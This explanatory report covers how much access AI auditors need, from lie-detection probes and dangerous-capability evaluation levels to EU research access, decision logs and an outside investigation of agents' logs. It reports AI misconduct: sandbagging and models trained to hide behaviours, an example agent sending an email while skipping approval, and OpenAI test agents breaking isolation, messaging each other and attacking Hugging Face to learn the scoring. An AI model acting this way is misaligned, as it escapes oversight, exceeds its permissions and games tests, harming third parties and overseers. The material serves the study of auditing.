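In the benefits example, a swap would mean the journalist submits a claimant from the poor district and gets back the system's answer for a similar claimant who lives elsewhere. Probes that used only the yes-or-no prediction could not detect this. Either answer is plausible on its own, so telling which was right would require learning the whole model. No number of extra queries made up for this, which is why it is the main weakness in the case for black-box access as a sufficient standard.

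How much access the auditor needs also depends on how carefully the developer cheats. The researchers chose substitute inputs that the model was about as confident on as the real ones. When they instead picked the most similar input with the opposite answer, the raw score was enough to detect the cheating almost perfectly, because the model was unusually unsure about those inputs. They did not test a developer that also forges the hidden layers, which would be more difficult but would make the cheating harder to detect.

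### Catching lies

For the third task, the researchers used conversations from Liars' Bench, a public collection of honest and dishonest replies by language models. The models came from Mistral, Google, Meta and Alibaba and had between 24 and 72 billion parameters. In the training conversations, a user asked whether a simple statement was true, such as that Bishkek is the name of a city. The model had hidden instructions either to answer truthfully or to deceive the user. The researchers gave the probe the question and the reply but not the instructions.

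A probe with 100 conversations and access to one hidden layer scored 0.92 on average. A probe with 3,000 conversations and no hidden layers scored 0.86 from the text alone and 0.90 when it also had word probabilities. A probe with both 3,000 conversations and one hidden layer scored 0.98. A developer would therefore help auditors more by letting them see a single layer than by giving them thirty times as many conversations.

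For Mistral's model, however, 3,000 conversations with word probabilities gave a higher score (0.88) than 100 with a hidden layer (0.85). With the text alone, scores ranged from 0.78 for Mistral's model to 0.91 for Google's. A rule based on tests of one model could require too much or too little access to another.

The probes did much worse on kinds of lie absent from their training data. In the three new kinds, a model denied knowing the answer to a dangerous question, chose the wrong option in a multiple-choice question after the user stated a harmful purpose, or described its own character as the opposite of what it normally claimed. With full access and all the training data, the average score fell from 0.99 on familiar lies to 0.67 on new ones. On the multiple-choice lies, the probes for Meta's and Mistral's models were no better than guessing.

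More access and data sometimes made detection worse. On the multiple-choice lies, the probe for Meta's model scored 0.57 using word probabilities and 0.49 using every hidden layer. This is probably because the probes learned features specific to the training lies, perhaps including traces of the instruction to deceive. So an auditor who reports that a lie detector scored 0.99 also needs to report which lies it was tested on.

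Even a detector that scores 0.99 can produce mostly false alarms when lies are rare. It might catch 95 percent of lies and wrongly flag 5 percent of honest replies. About half of the replies in the researchers' data were lies. If only 10 replies in 10,000 were lies, the same detector would catch nine or ten of them and wrongly flag about 500 honest ones.

*AuditBench* (2026) is further evidence that white-box tools do not always work best. It trained language models to have hidden behaviours, such as a secret loyalty or a habit of inventing citations, and not to confess to them. An AI agent then tried to identify each behaviour with different tools. The agent did best with black-box tools that helped it question the model. White-box tools raised its success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 percent on one group of models, but made almost no difference on another. These results are consistent with Casper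 and colleagues, since an auditor with white-box access can also use black-box tools, but they show that access helps little without a good method for using it.

### What the experiments mean for real audits

Goyal and colleagues recommend that rules for audits set access, data and computing power together for each kind of question. To compare flag rates in two districts, an auditor of the benefits system mostly needs permission to run many queries. An auditor who suspects that the office falsifies its answers needs to see inside the system or compare the answers with records of real decisions. If a company refuses one resource, an auditor can sometimes ask for more of another, but this does not always work, as the swapped answers show.

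The figures themselves should not go into a regulation. The classifiers had only 56 neurons in their hidden layers and worked on invented data with five inputs, so they cannot show how many queries an audit of a real credit-scoring system would need. The researchers could also train their fairness probes on 1,155 classifiers whose true gaps they knew, whereas a real auditor usually has one system and doesn't know its true gap. The language models were full-sized, but the study tested them on only one task, with conversations from a benchmark.

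The results are also a lower limit on what each level of access allows, because a better method might achieve more with the same access. For instance, the probes could not adapt each query to the previous answer, as a human auditor would.

### Access for tests of dangerous capabilities

Some evaluators test whether a frontier model could help someone build a biological weapon or carry out a cyberattack. The main danger is a false negative. A model may fail a test because it lacks the ability, but also because it refused, a filter blocked the answer, the evaluator prompted it poorly, or it underperformed on purpose (sandbagging). With ordinary black-box access, evaluators often cannot tell which of these happened.

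*Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* says that evaluators need access to the model, information about it and time, and combines these into three Access Levels. The levels describe what evaluators receive, whereas Brundage and colleagues' AI Assurance Levels describe how much confidence an audit can justify.

| | AL1 | AL2 | AL3 |
|---|---|---|---|
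| Access to the model | Queries, including to a version without refusal training; the model's reasoning; the option to switch filters off | Also word probabilities and retraining on the evaluator's own data | Also all internal values and full access to the filters |
| Information | The developer's standing instructions to the model, topics left out of training, basic statements about internal tests | Also detailed methods of internal tests | Also full internal reports and a breakdown of the training data |
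| Time | At least 20 working days | At least 20 working days | More than 20 working days |
| When it might suit | A minor update or a low-risk model | A significant jump in capability | A release decision that depends on the result |

AL1 is black-box access, but it gives evaluators much more than a customer gets. They can query a version of the model that doesn't refuse requests, which rules out refusal as the reason for a failed test. They can also read the model's reasoning, which may reveal another reason for the failure. At AL2, evaluators can retrain the model, which can bring out abilities that safety training has hidden. AL3 adds tools that may help detect sandbagging.

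The paper matches the levels to three standards in the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose models, which requires "appropriate" access without defining it precisely. On this reading, developers that sign the Code must provide at least AL1 and can already provide AL2. Other readings are possible. The levels are based on what developers and evaluators had made public by January 2026, when no outside evaluator was known to have tried white-box methods on a model with secret weights. Goodfire's work inside OpenAI could change that.

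One kind of access often cannot replace another. For example, a backdoor may remain very hard to find through queries even if the evaluator has read all the training data. But word probabilities can replace some queries, because they let an evaluator reach a reliable estimate with fewer, which helps when time is short.

Auditors often have little time. The Code treats at least 20 working days as appropriate for most evaluations, but outside evaluators had about one week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025. In a week, evaluators can run existing tests and find obvious problems, but they usually can't design new tests or repeat ones that went wrong.

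The outside investigation of the attack on Hugging Face was also constrained. According to Goyal and colleagues, three researchers had six days at OpenAI's offices to answer seven questions agreed in advance. They could not query the main model involved, so they lacked the access that Cen and Alur consider the minimum for an audit.

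## Query access: APIs for regulators and researchers

Customers of AI companies can put questions to any model on sale, a kind of access that the Hugging Face investigators lacked. Those who want to ask a lot of questions use an API, a connection through which one program sends requests to another and gets replies in a fixed format. A person typing into a chatbot might ask 50 questions in an hour, while a program can send thousands, changing one detail at a time and saving every reply.

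### Four arrangements called "API access"

People use "API access" for several arrangements that give outsiders very different things.

| | What outsiders can ask for | How often | Who can cut it off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary product interface | Anything the product accepts and its terms allow | As often as the customer's budget and the company's limits permit | The company |
| Research interface | Records, such as posts and view counts | Up to a fixed quota | The company, within any legal limits |
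| Regulator's interface | Whatever a law or agreement covers | As the law or agreement provides | The company, though it may risk a fine |
| Outside collection | Whatever users can see | Until the company blocks it | The company, by closing accounts or changing its website |

A researcher can use a chatbot's ordinary API to request career advice for invented people who differ only in name, and compare the replies. The company's app often adds its own instructions and filters, so its replies may differ from the API's, which makes the test weaker evidence about the app. Companies have reasons to limit even this access. Goyal and colleagues list studies in which people used an API to extract a model's training data, copy its abilities into another model or break its safeguards.

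Research APIs usually supply data about a platform but do not let researchers test its algorithm. TikTok's Research API is open to approved researchers in the United States and Europe. It accepts 1,000 requests a day, each for up to 100 videos or comments (Jeon, Moy and colleagues, *WhichTok?*, 2026). A researcher can find out how many people watched a video, but not which videos TikTok would recommend to a 15-year-old who had just watched it.

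Research interfaces and regulators' interfaces are both audit APIs, which let an authorised outsider use a program to query a system or retrieve data about it. A regulator's interface could offer much more than a researcher's, such as access to the model without its filters or to its training data.

Outsiders can also collect evidence without the company's help. They can use software to copy what a website displays, which is called scraping. They can set up test accounts, often called sockpuppets, to imitate users with chosen characteristics and record what the platform shows them. In data donation, real users hand over their own records. The company does not choose what data these methods collect, but it can easily disrupt them. For example, Pyktok, a free scraping tool, temporarily could not search by hashtag during Jeon and colleagues' study because TikTok had changed its pages.

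### Researchers' access under the Digital Services Act

Before the Digital Services Act (DSA), researchers depended on data that platforms volunteered, according to the European Commission's guidance on the Act (2025). Article 40 now gives them two legal routes to data from platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Both routes cover only research on systemic risks in the EU, such as harm to elections or children.

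Article 40(12) covers data that is already public on the platform. Researchers apply directly to the company, and those at non-profit organisations are eligible. The provision, as quoted in IDDP's *Tracking Transparency to Enable Research*, provides for access "without undue delay" and, "where technically possible, to real-time data".

Article 40(4) covers data that the public cannot see, such as how a platform profiles its users or flags problematic content. A regulator has to vet the researcher first. Most of the large platforms have their EU headquarters in Ireland, so the Irish media regulator, Coimisiún na Meán, usually decides. Its guide, *Vetted Researcher Data Access*, sets out the conditions. Applicants must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests and disclose their funding. They must also show that they need the data, publish their results free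 of charge and be able to protect the data. If the regulator is satisfied, it sends the platform a reasoned request. The platform can ask for changes if it does not have the data, or if access would endanger security or trade secrets.

The detailed rules for this second route took effect in October 2025. Regulators had approved no applications by mid-September 2026, according to *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act* (Bruns 2026), an account of a talk by Katrin Weller of the German research institute GESIS. Applications go through several rounds of questions, and a study of three platforms needs three applications. Regulators may get faster with experience, but nobody studying an election in the first half of 2026 could have used this route in time.

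Applicants also have to describe data they have never seen. Nearly every researcher at a 2025 workshop had this problem, according to the DSA Observatory's *Workshop Report* (2025). One suggestion was to make a small exploratory request first and use the results to write a better one. Participants also wanted platforms' internal policies and design decisions to count as data. In *Regulating a floating signifier*, Annabell (2026) points out that neither the DSA nor its detailed rules define "data", and argues that platforms use this gap to offer only predefined, anonymised statistics. Under that narrow definition, a researcher could get a table of how often a platform demoted posts but not the memo explaining why.

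Researchers have made more use of the route to public data, and their success depends heavily on the platform. The Weizenbaum Institute in Berlin tracks applications that researchers report to it. *Assessing the Operation of EU Social Media Data Access Mechanisms* (Bruns, 2026) gives the main finding, which is that X rejected about three quarters of applications while TikTok approved about three quarters. These figures are rough because researchers choose whether to report, but that alone is unlikely to explain so large a gap.

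Article 40 now also covers a general-purpose AI product. In August 2026 the Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large search engine (Peers, 2026, *Digital Services Act*). The DSA's special duties start four months after designation, so ChatGPT's begin around December 2026. It is unclear how much researchers will gain from the public-data route, since most chatbot conversations are private. Article 40(4) looks more promising, as vetted researchers might use it to request, for instance, figures on how often ChatGPT refuses questions about voting.

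Most journalists cannot use Article 40(4) of the Digital Services Act, because they do not belong to a research organisation. Hartmann, Laranjeira de Pereira and colleagues (2024), in *Addressing the Regulatory Gap*, call for the EU to extend access to journalists and NGOs. They also identify a larger gap in the AI Act, which gives researchers and civil society no access to data. For example, a university team that wants to study a credit-scoring system has no equivalent of Article 40 to use.

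### Governments' access to AI systems

The AI Act gives access rights only to public authorities. Under Article 74, developers of high-risk systems must give market surveillance authorities full access to their documentation and their training, validation and testing data sets. Where appropriate, authorities can get this access remotely through an API. They can also demand the source code, but only if they need it to assess compliance and have exhausted other checks or found them insufficient.

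Article 74 guarantees access to documents and data more clearly than to the running system. An API to a training set does not by itself let anyone submit an invented claimant and see the score, though authorities also have general powers to obtain a product and test it. They have had little occasion to use the article because the high-risk duties have not started yet.

Article 92 provides for access to general-purpose models. The Commission may evaluate a model to judge compliance when the developer's documents are not enough, or to investigate systemic risks. It can request access through an API or other technical means, including source code, and can appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation. The request must state its legal basis, purpose and deadline. A developer that refuses can be fined up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

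The Commission has been able to enforce this only since 2 August 2026, so there is no track record yet. The article does not specify how many queries evaluators get or whether they can switch off filters, so much will depend on the details of each request. A developer could try to offer evaluators little more access than an ordinary customer has.

The US arrangement is looser. A June 2026 executive order called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to top models up to 30 days before release. Thirty days is about 21 working days, roughly the minimum that the EU's Code of Practice considers appropriate for most evaluations, but the order's wording also allows much shorter periods.

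Developers are formally free to refuse, since the order disclaims any licensing requirement, but the government has other ways to apply pressure. An October 2026 article in Lawfare, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, describes two cases. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. OpenAI initially limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Outsiders cannot tell what government testers may ask a model or what they find, because the administration has refused to release information about the framework.

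Government testers may also face political pressure. PBS News' *AP sources* (November 2026) reported that a White House office had begun informally supervising staff at the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, a Commerce Department body that works on AI safety and is supposed to be independent. If officials with a political interest in a release can influence the tests, a favourable result is less trustworthy.

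### What research interfaces leave out

Researchers can check a research API by requesting posts that they have already collected independently. Entrena-Serrano, Degeling and colleagues did this in *TikTok's Research API* (2025), using about 260,000 TikTok video links donated by users. The API initially returned nothing for 70,239 of the videos. The researchers scraped TikTok to see which of these were still public, then requested them again in new batches and finally one at a time. About one in eight of the original videos were public on TikTok but unavailable through the API.

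Some of the gaps had a known cause. According to TikTok's documentation, the API excludes videos by creators in Canada. Almost 10,000 of the missing videos were advertisements. The API also left out videos by TikTok itself, including one in which its chief executive responded to a US bill to ban the app. The researchers could not explain about 15,000 of the failures, and the API's error messages did not help. The quota of 1,000 requests a day made it hard to investigate further, because testing the last 32,000 or so videos individually, twice each, would have taken about 64 days.

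Bekavac and Mayer (2026), in *Platforms' Research API Data Access*, used test accounts instead of data donations. They used one account to record what Instagram recommended before the 2024 US election and another to record what TikTok recommended around the 2025 German election, collecting more than 4,000 posts in total. The research APIs could supply about half of the Instagram posts and three quarters of the TikTok posts.

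The Instagram figure is out of date. For much of the study period, Meta gave full access only to posts from accounts with at least 25,000 followers, which excluded 49 percent of the posts shown to the test account. Meta has since cut the minimum to 100 followers, which would exclude only 2.5 percent of the same posts. On TikTok, deletion probably explains most of the missing quarter, because 23 percent of the posts were no longer on the platform by early March 2025.

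Deleted posts can still be important evidence. Of the political posts in the TikTok sample, 54 percent were online at the last check, compared with 79 percent of the others. Some of the posts that disappeared had passed a million views. A researcher who relies on the official interface would miss them. TikTok and Meta also require researchers to delete their copies of posts that later become unavailable, and Meta suspends the access of those who do not comply. The sample comes from one account's feed, so it cannot show how common this pattern is, but the deletion rule makes it difficult for anyone to find out.

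The interfaces also omit details about the posts they do supply. Instagram sent 236 data fields to the browser for one post, while Meta's research interface offered 100. Judging by their names, some of the missing fields record whether Instagram had detected AI-generated content or made a post harder to share, which an auditor of its moderation would want to know. Many of the other missing fields may be of no interest.

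Some of the data from TikTok's API has been wrong. In *Beyond the margin of error* (Pearson, Silver and colleagues, 2025), two teams compared the API with TikTok's website, one for videos about tobacco and the other for videos about elections. In data from before July 2024, the API regularly understated view counts by several orders of magnitude, so a video with a million views could appear to have had a few thousand. TikTok later seemed to fix this, but researchers studying the 2024 European elections had already encountered the fault. *Harnessing Big Data, Hindered by Bias* (Bai and Gu, 2026) compared 6,373 videos from 14 creators and still found inconsistencies, including view counts lower than those collected by hand.

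Even accurate records can mislead researchers if the interface selects them in a way they don't expect. In August 2025 Jeon and colleagues searched for the same hashtags and keywords through TikTok's API and through Apify, a commercial scraping service. The API returned hundreds of thousands of videos and Apify about 13,000, and the two sets had no videos in common. The API listed the newest videos first, so a search for "fyp", a very common tag, returned only videos from a six-minute period. Apify collected what TikTok's search pages displayed, which was mostly popular videos from several years. The API is probably better for studying what people post and the scraper for studying what TikTok promotes, but a researcher who had used only one of them might not have noticed the difference.

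YouTube's ordinary API has a similar problem. In *I'm Sorry Dave, I'm Afraid I Can't Return That*, Efstratiou (2025) ran identical searches on six past events and topics 16 times over 12 weeks. For some topics, the first and last sets of results shared only about 46 percent of their videos. Deletions cannot explain this, because later searches also returned old videos that earlier ones had missed. Requests for a particular video by its ID were much more consistent, so the API is more reliable for looking up known videos than for finding out which videos exist.

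The Commission has started to act on incomplete access. It fined X partly over researchers' access to data. In October 2025 it preliminarily found that Meta and TikTok had also breached Article 40(12), because their tools often left researchers with partial or unreliable data.

### When the auditor gets different answers

Most of these gaps look like company policies or engineering faults. A company could also deliberately give an auditor better answers than its users get. It knows which account belongs to the auditor and could send that account's queries to a more cautious version of the model. Goyal and colleagues' experiment with swapped answers showed that an auditor who sees only yes-or-no outputs may be unable to detect this.

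Volkswagen did something similar with its diesel cars. Their software detected the official emissions test and reduced pollution during it, which researchers exposed by measuring emissions on the road. An AI model may even behave better during a test without anyone at the company intending it, if it recognises the test from the wording.

Honest mistakes can have the same effect. In 2021 Facebook admitted that a data set it had given to academics left out about half of its US users. Fabio Giglietto, an Italian researcher, had noticed that the figures did not match a report Facebook had published. *Research opportunities and challenges of the EU’s Digital Services Act* cites Meta's work with academics on the 2020 US election as an example of how undisclosed changes to an algorithm can bias a study the platform helps to run.

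Both Volkswagen's critics and Giglietto relied on a second source that the company did not control for their purposes. An auditor of the benefits system could do the same by asking claimants to donate their files and decisions, then submitting the same data through the office's API. If the system always gives the same answer to the same input, every score should match. Suppose the office alters the answers in 1 percent of cases. With 300 randomly chosen files, the chance of missing all the altered answers is:

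0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05, or 5 percent

With 100 files it would be 37 percent. A mismatch would not prove cheating, because the office might have retrained the system or corrected a claimant's income since the original decision. Volunteers may also differ from other claimants, and the office might alter answers only for people who did not volunteer.

Chatbots rarely give the same answer twice, so an auditor has to compare patterns across many answers. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) tested companies that sell access to Meta's openly available Llama models. It compared the companies' answers with those of the original models and found a difference in 11 of 31 cases. Customers in those cases were not getting the original model, though the company may have compressed it to save money rather than to deceive an auditor. This method needs a trusted copy of the model. If the model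 is secret, the auditor can instead compare answers from the official audit account with answers from ordinary accounts that the company does not know are the auditor's.

Developers can also use cryptography to commit to one version of a model without revealing it. Before the audit, the developer runs the model file through a mathematical function that produces a short code, called a hash, and publishes the hash. If the developer later changes even one number in the model, the hash will be completely different. An inspector with access to the file can then recompute the hash and check that it matches the published one.

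This takes little work, and software companies already use hashes to let customers check downloads. But a commitment shows only that a file has stayed the same. The developer could keep the committed model and answer users with a different model. The commitment also has to cover any filters and standing instructions, since changing them can change the answers even if the model stays the same.

A zero-knowledge proof can close the first gap. The developer's computer produces an answer and a mathematical proof that the committed model computed it from a particular input. Anyone can check the proof without seeing the model. Users, or at least a random sample of them, need proofs too, because a proof for the auditor's queries doesn't show which model is used for everyone else. In the benefits example, each decision letter could carry a proof, but the claimant would still have to check that the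 office had used the right income and address.

Producing these proofs takes far more computing power than producing the answers. *zkLLM* (Sun, Li and Zhang, 2024) reported that a proof for one run of a language model with 13 billion parameters took just under 15 minutes, while an ordinary run takes a fraction of a second. Newer methods are likely to be faster, but frontier models are much larger. Proofs for a small scoring system, such as the one at the benefits office, would take much less computing power.

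As a less demanding alternative to a mathematical proof, some computer chips can sign a statement of which software and model they have loaded, usually with little loss of speed. The auditor then has to trust the chip's manufacturer and the security of the hardware, which a proof would not require.

| Check | What it can establish | Cost | Maturity in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison with users' answers | Whether the auditor and users get different results | Mostly staff time and the recruitment of volunteers | In regular use by researchers |
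| Cryptographic commitment | Whether the developer has changed the model | Very low | Standard technique, but rarely part of AI audits |
| Proof of each answer | Whether the committed model produced it | High for large models, moderate for small ones | Feasible for small models, mostly experimental for large ones |
| Signed statement from a chip | Which model the computer has loaded | Low if the chips support it | Commercially available, but dependent on trust in the hardware |

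The cryptographic methods establish only that the auditor tested the deployed model, not that the model is fair or safe. For now, comparison with the answers users receive is the only one of these checks that a journalist can start without the company's cooperation.

### Terms of service and safe harbours

This comparison requires independently collected data, and collecting it often breaks the company's rules. Platforms' terms commonly forbid scraping and fake accounts, and Bekavac and Mayer had to justify using test accounts despite such clauses. AI developers usually forbid attempts to get around a model's safeguards, but researchers have to make such attempts to test whether the safeguards work.

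A company can respond to outside research by closing the researcher's account. In August 2021 Facebook disabled the accounts of New York University researchers who were studying political advertising with data from volunteers' browsers, saying it was protecting users' privacy. Companies can also sue for breach of contract, and in the United States researchers have worried about prosecution under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, an anti-hacking law. In *Sandvig v. Barr* (2020), researchers planned to test job websites for discrimination using fictitious profiles. A federal court ruled that breaking the sites' terms would not by itself be a crime under the Act, but the sites could still close the profiles.

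*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor et al., 2024) proposes that AI developers make two promises to people who test their models in good faith and report flaws responsibly. The developer would promise not to sue them, which the paper calls a legal safe harbour, and not to suspend their accounts for the testing, which it calls a technical safe harbour. The technical safe harbour matters more day to day, since researchers are more likely to lose an account mid-study than to be sued.

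Developers object that they cannot easily tell a researcher from a criminal. Both may send a chatbot hundreds of requests for help with a cyberattack, and a criminal could claim to be doing research. Under the proposal, developers would let independent bodies such as universities approve researchers in advance, and people who lose their accounts could appeal. Many developers already run their own access programmes, but they choose who takes part, and critics may have trouble getting in. Approval by a university would be less open to favouritism, though it could exclude journalists and independent researchers with no academic connections.

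A voluntary safe harbour protects researchers only from companies that adopt it. The EU has gone somewhat further for platforms. The Commission complained, among other things, that X's terms barred eligible researchers from collecting public data themselves, including by scraping. This suggests Article 40(12) can override a ban on scraping, at least for researchers who meet its conditions. Entrena-Serrano and colleagues want the Commission to protect scraping more explicitly, because they needed it to discover what TikTok's API left out.

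None of this helps with the benefits system, which has no public interface. Unless the office or a court grants access, the journalist has to work from records of the system's past decisions.

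## Decision logs and what investigators can learn from them

A decision log is the record a system keeps of its inputs, outputs and actions, case by case. It is narrower than a case file, which also holds letters, bank statements and officials' notes. For the woman with the bank statements, the benefits office's log might contain this invented entry:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Time | 3 March 2026, 10:14:22 |
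| Case number | C-48213 |
| System version | 2.3, trained on data set 17 |
| Inputs | Monthly income €1,140; two children; district 9; 14 months on benefit |
| Score | 0.81 (the office investigates above 0.75) |
| Official's decision | Officer 31 opened an investigation at 10:14:51 |
| Outcome | No overpayment, 9 June 2026 |

*Record-Keeping*, aai-institute's guide for engineers, explains that an investigator can use the version and data-set numbers to trace the score back to the model that produced it and the data behind that model.

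An AI agent needs a longer log because it takes actions, such as searching files or sending emails, and chooses each step in light of the last one. People often call this kind of log a transcript. Suppose the office also had an agent that collected missing documents:

| Time | Agent's written reasoning | Action | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10:20:03 | The file has no payslip for February | Searched the office's documents | Found nothing |
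| 10:20:09 | The employer may have a copy | Drafted an email to the employer | Saved the draft |
| 10:20:15 | Waiting for approval would delay the case | Sent the email without approval | Employer replied with the payslip |

A log of only the result would show that the agent had obtained the payslip but not that it had skipped the approval. The reasoning column contains text the model generated before it acted. This text is often the best available evidence of what an agent was trying to do, but it can be incomplete or wrong about what influenced the model.

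### What a log can settle

The woman's entry shows that her district was among the inputs and that an official opened the investigation 29 seconds after the system produced the score. It also shows whether the office had the right income for her. With the whole log, the journalist could also count the investigations that found nothing and use that count to calculate the 7 percent and 3.5 percent figures, which the office could leave out of its own reports.

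The entry cannot show what her score would have been at another address. To find out, someone has to rerun version 2.3 with only the district changed. The log supplies the other inputs, but the office must also have kept a copy of that version, because testing version 2.4 would show how a different system behaves.

Occasionally a log is enough by itself to prove that an input affected the score. If the log contains every input and the system always gives the same score for the same inputs, then when two claimants differ only in their district and have different scores, the district must have caused the difference. But such pairs are rare when the inputs include income to the nearest euro.

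Logs reveal little about the people a system passes over. The office investigated 600 of its 10,000 claimants, so nobody knows how many of the other 9,400 were overpaid, and the journalist can't use the log to compare how many overpayments the system missed in each district. The log also doesn't record why the developers made district an input. The journalist would have to find the reason in memos and emails, or ask someone who remembers it.

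Investigators also struggle to reconstruct what officials do with a score. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that current logs mostly record inputs, outputs, tool calls, versions and errors, whereas many serious failures come from unclear roles or weak human oversight. The 29 seconds in the woman's entry could mean that the officer approved the flag without reading her file, or that the officer had read it the day before in another program. The first explanation would be much more likely if the same officer had opened 40 investigations in a row at that speed, but investigators could see that pattern only in a log with both times.

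### What the EU AI Act requires

Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The log must cover events that help identify risks and significant changes, help monitor the system after its release, and help the deployer supervise its operation. Like the other high-risk duties, this one does not apply until December 2027 at the earliest.

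The article lists the fields a log must contain only for remote biometric identification, such as a system that compares faces in a crowd with a list of suspects. It has no such list for hiring or benefits systems. The biometric logs must include the start and end of each use, the database the system searched, the input that led to a match and the people who verified the result. An investigator could use them to study false matches, but they would be less helpful for studying missed matches, because the required fields don't include inputs that produced no match.

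Article 19 of the EU AI Act requires developers to keep the logs they control, and Article 26 requires the same of deployers. Both groups must keep the logs for a period that suits the system's purpose and lasts at least six months, unless other law, especially data-protection law, provides otherwise.

Six months can be too short a time to keep logs. The system flagged the woman on 3 March, and the investigation ended on 9 June. If she contacts the journalist in October, the office may already have deleted the log entry. She could argue that a suitable period for a benefits system has to cover the time people need to complain, but winning that argument would not restore the entry. The Act makes developers keep their technical documentation for ten years, so a description of how the system was built can easily still exist after the entry about her is gone.

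The phrase "under their control" causes another difficulty, because the office may have no log at all if the developer runs the system on its own servers. Flux Point Studios, a software company, warns customers against relying on their supplier's logs, because a system often stays in use after the contract for it ends. IAPP, a professional association for privacy specialists, finds that most medium-sized companies have retention policies but often can't prove that these cover a particular AI system, or that anyone knows how to retrieve its logs.

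Article 21 of the EU AI Act lets a competent authority obtain logs from a developer if it gives reasons, and requires the authority to keep them confidential. The article does not cover deployers, which have a more general duty to cooperate with authorities. Neither rule gives journalists or NGOs a right to the logs. People affected by a decision are somewhat better placed. According to the European Commission's *Article 26*, deployers must inform people about AI-assisted decisions that concern them, so they would at least know there was a log entry to ask for. Data-protection law gives them a right to a copy of their personal data, which should include much of that entry.

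### Standards for logging

Developers will look to technical standards for the details that Article 12 leaves out. Standards bodies are working on an international standard for AI logging, ISO/IEC 24970, and a European one, EN 18229-1, which refers to it. If the EU formally recognises a European standard, developers who follow it are presumed to comply with the matching part of the Act. *Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026) reported in June that the international standard had reached its final draft and the European one was open for comments, so neither was finished.

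*EU AI Act* (2025), an article by the German technology association VDE, summarises an earlier draft of the international standard. In that draft, the three triggers for a log entry are normal operation, automatic monitoring and human intervention. Entries describe errors in detail, including their severity, any attempts to recover and whether the system notified a user. They also record times, the components involved and, where privacy permits, the users. The draft does not require a fixed format.

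This emphasis on errors helps engineers more than the journalist. The system is working as its developers intended when it flags the woman, so there is no error code to find. The draft may still capture her case, because the contents list in DIN's *Künstliche Intelligenz* (2025), the German edition, includes users' requests and their results among the triggers, along with unwanted bias and inputs unlike those the system was built for. But under the European draft, developers use their own risk management to identify the events worth logging, so a developer that never considered differences between districts might not record the district.

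### Privacy

A log entry detailed enough to explain a decision can also embarrass someone. The woman's entry includes details of her income and family, and a chatbot's logs may include questions about an illness or a crime. The amended Act, reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), confirms that data-protection law applies to personal data processed under it. That law generally forbids organisations to collect more personal data than they need or to keep it longer than necessary. An office can therefore have a sound privacy reason for deleting old entries, but it could also use that reason as an excuse to delete entries that embarrass it.

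Replacing names with codes helps protect people's privacy, provided the office stores the key separately, but it does not make the entries anonymous. Neighbours might recognise a mother of six in a small district from her entry even without her name.

The office can reduce the conflict by giving each person only the detail they need. The journalist needs only counts of claimants, flags and fruitless investigations in each district, but a regulator who suspects that the counts are wrong needs the individual entries. The office could also delete data in stages. Once the time for complaints has passed, it could remove the case number, income and family details but keep the version, district, score and outcome. Nobody could then rerun the woman's case, but anyone with the remaining data could still calculate the 7 and 3.5 percent. If the office removed the district too, that comparison would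 be impossible.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

The largest known test of what outsiders can learn from agents' logs came after AI agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026. OpenAI was testing how well the agents could exploit software flaws. They were supposed to work in isolation, but about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 went on to join the attack. Their main aim seems to have been to learn how OpenAI scored its test.

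The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that at least a week passed between the first problematic behaviour and OpenAI's discovery that its own models were responsible. By then Hugging Face had contacted the FBI. OpenAI had detailed transcripts of what its agents were doing, but having them did not ensure that anyone understood them in time.

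Goyal and colleagues note that California's SB 53 did not oblige OpenAI to report the event. OpenAI nevertheless agreed to an outside investigation by two staff members of METR and one of Redwood Research, an AI safety research organisation. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes the investigators' findings and the terms of their access.

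The investigators agreed on seven questions with OpenAI: which models took part, what instructions the agents had, what they did and in what order, how they reasoned, whether they tried to conceal their actions, whether they collaborated, and, at OpenAI's request, whether the nature of the test contributed. The original plan was for two days at OpenAI's offices, but the company invited the investigators back twice, for a total of six days.

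| Visit | Main material |
|---|---|
| 29–31 July | About 285 transcripts that OpenAI had found by searching for signs of the break-in |
| 5–6 August | The same transcripts, with answers about how OpenAI had chosen them, and further experiments |
| 15–16 August | 1,196 transcripts, some of them already in the first set, of agents that had used the message board |

The third visit mattered a great deal because the first set of transcripts was a poor guide to how agents in general had behaved. Those transcripts were chosen for signs of a break-in, so they would include few agents that had used the message board but stayed out of the attack. In all, the investigators reviewed about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' unedited reasoning. They also pieced together more than 70,000 messages and files from 1.2 million message board entries, and spoke to nine OpenAI researchers in some depth.

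To check for gaps, they picked 100 messages at random and searched the transcripts for the action that had produced each one. They concluded that the agents in their data accounted for well over 95 percent of the relevant activity on the board, but that the data captured a bit over 90 percent of that activity because parts of many transcripts were missing. The journalist could run a similar check at the benefits office by collecting 100 decision letters from claimants and asking to see the log entry for each.

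The transcripts also lacked the times of individual actions, and OpenAI said it could not reconstruct them with the time and computing power available. The investigators estimated the times and checked their method against 20 exact times from OpenAI.

The most serious gap was that outside investigators had no access to the main model, which accounted for about 95 percent of the agents in the attack. OpenAI said that it had deactivated and encrypted the model after the incident and that its own researchers could not use it either. This was a reasonable precaution with a model that had just attacked another company, but it meant that nobody outside OpenAI could test whether the model would behave better or worse in a slightly different situation.

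### Using AI to read the logs

Many of the transcripts were millions of tokens long (tokens are the word fragments that language models process). Even at one million tokens each, or roughly 750,000 words, a person reading 250 words a minute would need about 50 hours per transcript. Reading all 1,300 would take about 65,000 hours, which is more than 30 years of full-time work.

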